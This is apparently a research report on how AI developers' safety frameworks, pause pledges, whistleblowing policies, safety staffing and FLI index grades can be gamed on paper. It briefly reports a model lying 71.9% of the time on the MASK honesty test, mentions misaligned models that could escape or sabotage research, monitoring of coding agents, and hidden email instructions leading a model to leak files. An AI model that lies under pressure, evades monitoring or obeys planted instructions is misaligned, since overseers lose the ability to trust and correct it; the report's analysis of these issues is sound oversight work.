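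Organisations are less able to substitute documents for real improvement when the public can check the outcome. The public can check toxic emissions and crash injuries, but it can also check surgical deaths, and ratings did harm there. The outcome also has to include cases that the rated organisation cannot turn away. Researchers can confirm an improvement only where someone has measured the outcome, which partly explains why the known improvements are in outcomes that can be checked. Ratings may also have improved some practices that nobody measures. The most serious harms from AI are too rare to count in this way.

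Chatterji and Toffel's results directly support the third condition, that real improvement should be cheap. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model suggests that this cost matters mainly relative to the cost of looking better. For many companies, a sustainability report costs far less than a cleaner factory. Similarly, an AI developer under outside pressure can publish its existing whistleblowing policy for much less than it would cost to investigate every complaint properly.

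Repeated measurement has the weakest support, because none of these studies compares a recurring rating with a one-time rating. IIHS got better results by later testing other seats, so testing something new may matter more than repeating the same test. The transparency index's third edition identified information that OpenAI and AI21 Labs had withdrawn, but the prospect of another edition had not deterred them.

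## Do published safety policies describe what AI companies do?

For most AI developers, the safety framework is the fullest public account of how the company plans to prevent a catastrophe. FLI found these frameworks at five of the nine companies in its 2026 index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a fairly typical safety policy. For each dangerous capability it tracks, such as hacking, OpenAI describes two levels, High and Critical. Before a release, its staff run automated tests, sometimes bring in experts for harder tests, and report to an internal Safety Advisory Group. A model that reaches High needs extra safeguards, and the group advises on whether they are strong enough. OpenAI's leaders can reject that advice, and a committee of its board can overrule the leaders. If a model reaches Critical, the framework calls for a halt to development.

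Anyone can check whether a company has a safety framework, what the company promises in it and how the wording has changed. If the company publishes its test results, outsiders can sometimes check whether a release followed the framework. They rarely learn what the company's advisory group recommended or whether leaders followed the advice.

### What a score for a framework measures

SaferAI, whose researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in 2025, groups its criteria under four headings, which FLI also uses:

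- **Risk identification:** whether the company searches systematically for dangers.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds.
- **Risk treatment:** whether it plans safeguards and keeps checking that they work.
- **Risk governance:** whether someone is accountable and someone independent is watching.

A company can do better on all four by redrafting its framework. FLI found that Google DeepMind's framework doesn't mention a channel for staff to report problems or any protection against retaliation. But the company does have an internal whistleblowing policy, which it shared in FLI's survey. Adding a sentence about that policy would fill the gap in the framework without changing anything for staff.

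Scorers can also credit an old promise as new. FLI's evidence sheet describes Anthropic's plan for a yearly outside review of whether the company follows its procedures as "a positive change from previous commitments". But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) already contained that promise, almost word for word.

Precise wording in a safety policy still has some value. Outsiders can more easily tell when a company breaks a precise promise, and employees can hold their managers to it.

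### Who still promises to pause?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The table compares version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

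| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't yet provide the security a model needs | Pause training of equally or more capable models until it can | "Strongly consider pausing" |
| A competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, but must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act | No firm duty to delay |
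| Anthropic has a clear lead in "highly capable" models | No special rule | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | No special rule | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or that AI has helped to double the speed of AI progress.

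Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the rewrite. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no single company could achieve some of the later safeguards. The research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. That would have been a clear case of gaming, because the pledge would have stayed in the policy but required little.

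Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the old policy misled people. He writes that Anthropic had always been free to revise it, but readers could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In a comment on the piece on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

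Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and that keeping the pledge while relying on the exception for careless competitors would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They prefer an honest retreat from the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but he also thinks it is better to break a commitment openly than to break it silently later.

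Williams and Freund still see the policy change as a loss. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker requirements and tightens them if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. But Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

Dropping a pledge isn't gaming as this report defines it, since it makes the company look worse. It is harder to judge whether making the pledge was gaming. Anthropic gained trust for a promise before it had to give up much to keep it, as companies in Bams and van der Kroft's study gained ESG points for targets. If Anthropic would never have paused, its policy promised more than it would have done for more than two years, and version 3.0 made the text more accurate. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have paused, because it withdrew the pledge before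 it had to choose between pausing and breaking it. Anthropic says the old policy did affect its practice by pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic now also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met one goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic had promised to build a method that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. Setting that comparison in advance makes the goal harder to fudge than a promise to improve, although Anthropic also judged the result.

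FLI's reviewers found that three other companies had weakened their pledges too, though FLI doesn't set the old and new wording side by side:

- **OpenAI** can now adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors do. It must say so publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising and remain more protective than the others. Its framework still calls for a halt at Critical, so it has weakened its pledge without abandoning it.
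- **Google DeepMind** has "effectively voided" its earlier commitments to pause, according to FLI. It releases a model only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk, but FLI couldn't establish which body can stop a launch against the wishes of executives.
- **Meta** has retreated as well. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk can demand more tests or safeguards before approving a release.

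A promise that depends on what competitors do may never take effect. If two companies each promise to pause only when the other does, both can continue development indefinitely without breaking their promises.

The risk of fines also gives developers a reason to promise little. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's SB 53, may be an example. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' policies, calls the framework much thinner than Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy and says it contains no binding safeguards. On this view, Anthropic puts its detailed promises where no regulator can enforce them. FLI describes the framework more favorably, noting that it covers hacking and harmful manipulation, which the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves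 out, and that it links each level of danger to a safety argument Anthropic has to make.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. FLI's summary of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards for that level as security controls and protections against misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). According to Gallagher, OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the safeguards that go with the rating, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

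OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require protection against misalignment only when a model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's view of the danger is reasonable, since a model that is good at hacking but can't carry out a long plan is less likely to escape or sabotage research. OpenAI gave FLI much the same explanation in its survey answers, and described a system that monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. But this reasoning justifies the rule OpenAI says it meant to write, and FLI's summary of the published rule fits the critics' reading better. If OpenAI can't reliably measure long-range autonomy, it can't be confident that a model lacks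 it. In June 2026 FLI still listed the April 2025 version of the framework as the latest, so OpenAI had apparently not yet rewritten the clause.

Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. Vague wording helps a company in that position, especially if it could be fined for breaking its own rules. This doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the clause vaguely on purpose, and the company disclosed the possible shortfall itself.

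A dispute that month concerned whether Google's risk tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests covered it. Google later said it had run further tests before the launch.

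A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, but the company may still have done the testing its framework required. Outsiders couldn't check, because Google hadn't published the results.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's framework contains a number that outsiders can check. Gallagher reports that the August 2025 version barred the release of any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

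xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a loss of control is arguably more dangerous with a model that takes actions by itself, as coding models often do. An exception for coding models could have been sensible, but xAI would have been more convincing if it had written the exception into the framework a week earlier.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just below the limit. (Gallagher calls this its honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit only makes sense if it is the rate of lying.) On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a model that scores 49% may be no more honest than one that scores 51%. A company that aims only to get below a limit has no reason to go much further, as with charitable giving near KLD's threshold.

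In June 2026 FLI still listed the August 2025 framework as xAI's latest, so the limit probably still applied. It may not have constrained xAI much. FLI quotes xAI's reasoning that the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", and its reviewers found no procedure that connects a failed test to a decision about release. The reviewers often urge developers to adopt measurable thresholds, and xAI's number made the problem easy to spot. The number would have been more useful if the framework had also stated which models it covered and what would happen if one failed.

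### What companies say about their own progress

FLI asked developers how much of their safety frameworks they had put into practice. The table shows their answers next to the grades FLI's reviewers gave the frameworks.

| Company | Its answer | Framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress | C+ |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | B- |
| Meta | Substantially implemented | C- |
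| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented | C |

Companies that chose "substantially implemented" on the form were asked to name the missing parts and say when they would be ready. Neither Anthropic nor Meta named any.

These answers are of little use for judging which company is safest, because each company is measured against its own promises. Suppose one developer promises 20 safeguards and has 15 in place, while another promises five and has all five. The second can truthfully answer "fully implemented" with a third as many safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework describes no audits and names no executive in charge of risk, so the company has less to implement. Google DeepMind also limited its answer to what the policy and "the risks we have detected" require.

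Self-reporting can also penalise candour. OpenAI told FLI that many of its own staff were using the model before outside testers had finished their work. FLI then advised OpenAI to assess risks before broad internal use. The four companies that ignored the survey received no such advice, although their practice may be worse. A company that notices this may answer fewer questions next time.

FLI's reviewers graded OpenAI's framework above Google DeepMind's, so they don't seem to have taken the answers about implementation at face value. A customer who saw only those answers would probably rank Google DeepMind above OpenAI.

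Some answers contradict themselves. When asked whether it had released the same version of its model that it tested, Google DeepMind chose an option saying it had made further changes and described them all in its documentation. But it said in its comments that the changes were very minor and that the summary published with Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention them.

### Whistleblowing policies and the people who use them

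By June 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy. FLI's score and AIWI's campaign probably put some pressure on Anthropic, and a scandal or regulators probably put some on OpenAI, as AIWI implied. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details in FLI's survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

FLI found the policies strongest on how to make a report and weakest on what happens afterwards. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on parts of the process such as investigation standards. Soltes's test of corporate hotlines couldn't show how companies investigated reports either. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and added a way to ask informally about a possible breach. These changes make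 it easier to raise a concern but don't show how the company handles it.

Meta has the widest gap between policy and conduct. FLI calls its whistleblowing policy reasonable, and Meta promises in its safety framework to protect employees who report problems in good faith. But FLI's reviewers marked the company down for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement", a contract that bars someone from criticising the company, and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Meta may well follow its policy for internal reports while using contracts to stop public criticism. An employee deciding whether to speak up is still likely to give more weight to how Meta treated its last critic than to the policy. The case is good evidence that Meta's policy and conduct differ, but it doesn't show that Meta wrote the policy to improve its image.

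Anthropic publicly promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns, but outsiders can't read the contracts.

FLI's reviewers also saw conflicts between policy and track record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, though some of these conflicts rest on allegations. They disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where nobody had publicly reported retaliation. The lack of reports could mean that these companies treat critics well or that their critics keep quiet.

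### Is a rewritten policy gaming or learning?

A company may change its policy because it has learned something. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its safety policy in 2023, language models mostly answered questions in a chat window. Now they can use computers and work through long tasks on their own, so some of the old rules were bound to fit badly.

The timing of a policy change can be a warning sign. Anthropic relaxed one rule just after breaking it and another just as it began to apply. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the month it first introduced a stricter set of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.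 It argued that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to get a stolen copy. Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic recorded both changes publicly.

The direction of the changes also matters, because a company that is really learning should sometimes make its rules stricter. Anthropic made changes in both directions in 2026. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on the policy, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. In July it stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees.

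The rule on AI that does AI research is the hardest to judge. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do that job, but that this was becoming harder to establish. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. It looks as if Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid reaching it. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the old policy didn't require one.

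According to Gallagher, Karnofsky has said that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. If he is right about the pressure, Anthropic should be more willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold now that crossing one has milder consequences. It did so in November, in a company filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The filing says Anthropic has met the new research threshold, based on the progress it expects rather than on its current models. Outside scrutiny may also have played a part, since the filing came five days after METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

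Internal records would be better evidence than the published text of why a company changed a safety rule. If staff had documented problems with the rule before it became a burden, and the safeguards stayed as strong after the change, the company was probably learning. If managers asked for new wording only after hearing that a model would fail the old test, and the safeguards then weakened, the company was probably gaming its policy.

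## What do counts of safety staff tell an outsider?

The counts of safety staff available to outsiders are mostly estimates, and they don't all measure the same thing. A count looks like solid evidence of how seriously an AI developer takes safety because adding a researcher takes months and a salary, while a company can rewrite a policy in an afternoon.

### Three ways to count

The best-known figure comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Olson called the staffing figures "a rough estimate", and Mentat says she did not disclose her method or define a safety role.

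Individual companies differ widely from the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures belong to the same tally, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

OpenAI's figure also depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) and only about 16 remained. OpenAI grew quickly after that, but it probably didn't grow this group twelvefold in under two years, so a good part of the difference must come from counting other kinds of safety work.

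Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied vacancies for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, they found that research made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles in early March 2026 and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They gave no separate share for safety. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total and about 50 for research, only some of which would have been for safety research. Vacancies are also a poor guide to current staff, since one listing may lead to ten hires or none.

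Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* examined published research instead. A program collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, and an AI model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, contrary to the two companies' reputations. But one reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which the program had not searched. Another argued that developers rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so their published work can't show what share of all their research is about safety. Finke had already called the connection between published research and all research dubious.

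Averaging these figures or checking one against another makes little sense, because a safety team of 50 with no vacancies and no publications would add 50 to Olson's count and nothing to the other two.

### What developers tell FLI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks developers in its survey to list each team that works mainly on technical safety research, describe its work, and estimate its full-time technical staff, counting each person only once. The table compares the answers in FLI's July 2026 index with those in its July 2025 and December 2025 editions.

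| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Confidential | 20–30, in its evaluation, safety and post-training teams | "10+", in its Safety Center |
| xAI | Three safety engineers and one person in product safety | Blank | Did not take part |
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Seven areas of work, no number | Eight areas of work, no number |
| Anthropic | Did not take part | Names of teams, no number | Names of teams, no number |
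| Google DeepMind | Did not take part | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | Did not take part | Did not take part | Names of teams, no number |

Z.ai may not have lost any safety staff, even though its count seems to have halved in six months. The earlier figure included the post-training team, which shapes how a model behaves after its initial training and does much besides safety. The latest edition's only figure, "10+", has no upper limit. Z.ai describes the Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against people who try to trick the model, so the figure doesn't clearly include anyone doing long-term safety research.

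OpenAI's list grew because the company added its Preparedness team, which it had set up in 2023. A reader who compared the two lists could easily mistake the team for a new one.

xAI gave the most exact answer of all in July 2025 and left the question blank in December. By 2026 FLI was saying that it saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company with four safety staff has an obvious reason not to repeat the number. It is harder to say why the larger developers don't give one. Their numbers may be lower than outsiders assume, or they may want to keep staffing secret from competitors, or they may not have agreed internally on whom to count.

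### Changing the count without hiring anyone

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 30 do alignment research, 50 are engineers who build content moderation tools, and 40 keep the product running reliably.

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 30 | 3% |
| Alignment researchers and content-moderation engineers | 80 | 8% |
| Both groups and product-reliability staff | 120 | 12% |

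The company can quadruple its reported share of safety staff by changing the definition of safety work. It can do this without lying, because all 120 people may prevent some kind of harm, and a parent worried about abusive content would want to count the moderation engineers. But an investor who read that 12% of the staff worked on safety, and took this to mean research on catastrophic risks, would overestimate the share doing that research by a factor of four. The 12% would be accurate but wouldn't answer the investor's question, just as a training completion rate doesn't show whether the training works.

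Safety staff can also fall as a share of the company because the rest of it grows. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a critical blog post, put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March and reported that the company planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If 200 of them worked on safety throughout, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5% without anyone leaving. Whether that matters depends on whether the amount of safety work grows too. Hiring 1,000 salespeople doesn't increase the number of people needed to check new models for dangerous abilities, but releasing twice as many models does.

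### What a headcount leaves out

Even a clearly defined count gives a new graduate the same weight as the head of a research team. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. Sharma's departure letter, quoted in Intelligibberish, described "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". The resignation would lower a headcount by one, and Anthropic could restore the number within weeks by hiring a replacement.

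A safety team's headcount can stay the same despite high turnover. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired in the previous two years were still there, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures cover all employees, and retention among safety staff may differ. But if a safety team loses a third of its recent hires and replaces them all, its size stays the same while its members have less experience with the company's models.

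A safety team's authority probably matters more than its size. Five people who can block a release may delay more dangerous releases than two hundred who can only advise. FLI recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

Some safety research also makes a product easier to sell. Businesses won't let a model handle their email if a hidden instruction in a message can make it leak their files, so a developer would work on that problem even if it cared only about revenue. This work makes people safer, but it is weaker evidence that the company would pay for research with no commercial use, such as a study of whether future models might deceive their developers.

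Safety researchers also need computing power, because experiments on large models require many expensive chips. This is one reason a promise of chips can sound more serious than a promise of staff.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit researchers, who had reason to rely on the figure when deciding whether to apply.

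OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. If that was 100 units and the company later had 1,000, it could keep the promise with 20 units, or 2% of the new total. OpenAI also had four years to deliver and didn't say how much the team would get each year.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into its four-year plan.

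In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". This wording could cover far more than research on superhuman AI, much as the invented company broadened who counted toward its headcount. Depending on what OpenAI counts as a safety effort, the 20% might include the filters that check ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which the company would have to run anyway.

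The evidence that OpenAI failed to give the team what it had promised is fairly strong, though it comes mainly from people who worked there or knew the team. It doesn't show that OpenAI made the promise in bad faith, since demand for ChatGPT may have used up chips that managers had expected to spare. A published record of how much computing power each kind of safety work received would help settle the question.

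Pledges of money can be just as hard to interpret. FLI's survey asked whether OpenAI had a plan to keep highly advanced AI controllable. In its answer, OpenAI mentioned that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had committed $25 billion to "health and curing disease" and "technical solutions to AI resilience", but didn't say how much would go to each. Money spent on curing diseases doesn't help keep AI controllable. The Foundation has also promised to invest at least $1 billion of the total within a year of March 2026, with AI resilience as a core focus. That is easier to check, but resilience includes a youth AI safety institute as well as basic safety research.

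### When a safety team disappears

OpenAI said it was dissolving the Superalignment team to integrate its work more deeply across the company's research. It has since broken up at least two related groups. One was the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI. That team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and its members moved to other teams.

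The third was Mission Alignment, which was meant to ensure that OpenAI's work benefits humanity. The news site Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Intelligibberish says the team had seven members and lasted 16 months. It also says that the team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and that OpenAI reassigned the others. OpenAI called this a "routine reorganization", according to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, which accuses the company of setting up safety teams as proof of responsibility and dissolving them once they get in the way.

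The closures fit that accusation, but they would look the same if OpenAI had moved the work elsewhere. It is also unclear whether any of Mission Alignment's seven members did the kind of technical research FLI asks about. Headlines about dissolved safety teams can mislead, as headcounts can, because both depend on which jobs have "safety" in the name.

A company may have good reason to spread its safety staff across teams. A separate safety team may learn about a new model only when it is nearly finished, while someone who works alongside the people training it can object to a bad design in the first week. In a forum discussion titled *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, one contributor bets that researchers who make AI more capable would take safety more seriously if they ate lunch every day with a worried colleague. A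 company that wanted outsiders to see a large safety headcount might keep its safety staff in one visible team, even if this made them less useful.

Spreading safety researchers across product teams has drawbacks too. A researcher may report to a manager who wants to launch on time, and may gradually shift to fixing ordinary bugs. From outside, this looks the same as successful integration. An outsider would need to know how many of the safety team's former members still spend most of their time on safety a year later, and who decides their pay and promotion.

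### What would make a count informative

A useful count would start with a fixed definition. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET first defined AI development work, then used job postings and worker profiles to estimate how many Americans were doing it and how many more workers employers wanted. Someone could do the same for safety staff, although counting by job title alone would bring back the problem of relabelling. If a developer had to change its definition, it could recalculate earlier years to match, as companies do when they change their accounting methods.

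A company should also report the number of staff in each safety function separately. If the invented company loses ten alignment researchers over the next year and hires 30 more content-moderation engineers, a combined count of safety staff would rise by 20 and hide the loss of researchers.

| Function | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 30 | 20 |
| Content moderation | 50 | 80 |
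| Product reliability | 40 | 40 |
| All "safety" staff | 120 | 140 |

The total number of safety staff rises by a sixth while the number working on alignment research falls by a third. The same breakdown would let a company with no central safety team get credit for safety staff in its other teams, provided it counted them by the share of time they spend on each function.

A company could hire 50 safety researchers and ignore their work, but it would have to pay 50 salaries, whereas relabelling existing staff as safety researchers costs almost nothing. To check for relabelling, an outside auditor could compare the reported figures with payroll records and organisation charts. The auditor could then use an anonymous survey to ask a random sample of the staff what they had worked on in the past month and whether they had the computing power to do it.

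## What do safety grades and test scores tell an outsider?

Outsiders are more likely to see a letter grade or a model's percentage score on a safety test than a developer's payroll records. Anthropic received a C+ in each of the last three editions of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) AI Safety Index. The unchanged grade does not show that, over the year those editions span, Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy and weakened its promise to pause development, or that FLI changed its indicators and its panel of reviewers.

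### How FLI's grades have moved

The Future of Life Institute's first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. United Nations University's *AI safety alert* lists a C for Anthropic, a D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a D- for xAI. All four had better grades by July 2025, but FLI had also revised its indicators. The next three editions are easier to compare.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
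|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Average of these seven | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
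| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey responses | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Scores rose for six of the seven companies in December 2025 and fell for six of the seven in July 2026. Either most of the industry improved and then got worse within a year, or FLI's grading changed. Two reviewers joined the panel in December, and by July two others had left and one more had joined. If five reviewers graded each domain and FLI replaced one of them with someone who marked every company a full letter lower, every overall score would fall by 0.2 points, slightly more than the average fall in July. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

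The new indicators explain little of the fall. In July 2026 FLI added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a better grade in that domain and two got a worse one. In information sharing, where the indicators stayed the same, six of the eight did worse.

Grades can also change while the graded document stays the same. OpenAI's safety framework went from a C in July 2025 to a C+ in December, apparently for the same April 2025 text. A one-step change is therefore weak evidence that a company has done anything. On the July 2026 scorecard, a drop of 0.03 points lowered OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C.

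Two of Anthropic's domain grades moved in surprising directions. In FLI's December 2025 edition, its governance grade fell from A- to B-, even though FLI praised it for sharing more about its whistleblowing policy. FLI had just moved its lobbying indicator out of that domain, which probably removed a strong result for Anthropic, since the company had been relatively supportive of AI safety laws. Three of the four remaining indicators concerned whistleblowing. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks later rose from C+ to B- after it weakened its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also judged the new text the most detailed of any company's.

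DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved. In July 2025 FLI had warned that its method favoured Western companies because it gave so much credit for self-regulation and disclosure. In December its reviewers credited Chinese companies for things that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content. Part of DeepSeek's rise was therefore probably a correction to the index, but the later fall is harder to explain.

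The evidence of real improvement is strongest for Meta. FLI's reviewers found that it had run more internal and external tests and had published a fuller safety framework. But it also answered FLI's survey for the first time, which gave the reviewers more to credit.

### Which indicators can a company raise on paper?

The table sorts FLI's 37 indicators from July 2026 by the most direct way for a company to raise its score on each one. The sorting is this report's own, based on FLI's definitions.

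| What would raise the indicator | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a document or statement | 11 | The four safety framework indicators; whistleblowing policy; the standing instructions given to a model |
| Signing or answering something | 5 | The EU's Code of Practice; the Seoul commitments; FLI's own survey |
| Scoring well on a public test | 4 | Two Stanford benchmarks; TrustLLM; the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks |
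| Changing an observable practice | 17 | Outside testing before release; watermarking; military work; lobbying |

A company could therefore raise 16 of the 37 indicators with a document, a statement, a signature or a set of answers. Some of these classifications are debatable. Safety research counts here as a practice because a company has to do the research before it can publish it. Incident reporting also counts as a practice, although FLI gives credit for promises to report as well.

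Because each domain has the same weight, the four framework indicators together count as much as the nine on current harms. If reviewers also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, documents and statements would account for about 37% of the overall grade, signatures and answers for 8%, tests for 7% and practices for 47%. The indicator for answering FLI's survey would make up a sixtieth of that grade, so going from F to A+ on it would add 0.07 points, more than twice what OpenAI lost in July 2026. In practice reviewers choose their own weights, so these figures are only a rough guide.

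Some of the 17 practices are easier to game than others. Lawsuits, military contracts and lobbying leave records that the company doesn't write. But FLI relies mainly on a company's own account of how it monitors the models it uses internally, so a well-written account could earn credit for weak monitoring.

### Do companies object, or respond?

Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models. It also argued that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on it.

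Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which grades whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A company can hardly prevent this once anyone can download the model. FLI does give credit for letting outside researchers use a company's models, but only as one part of its indicator on support for external safety research.

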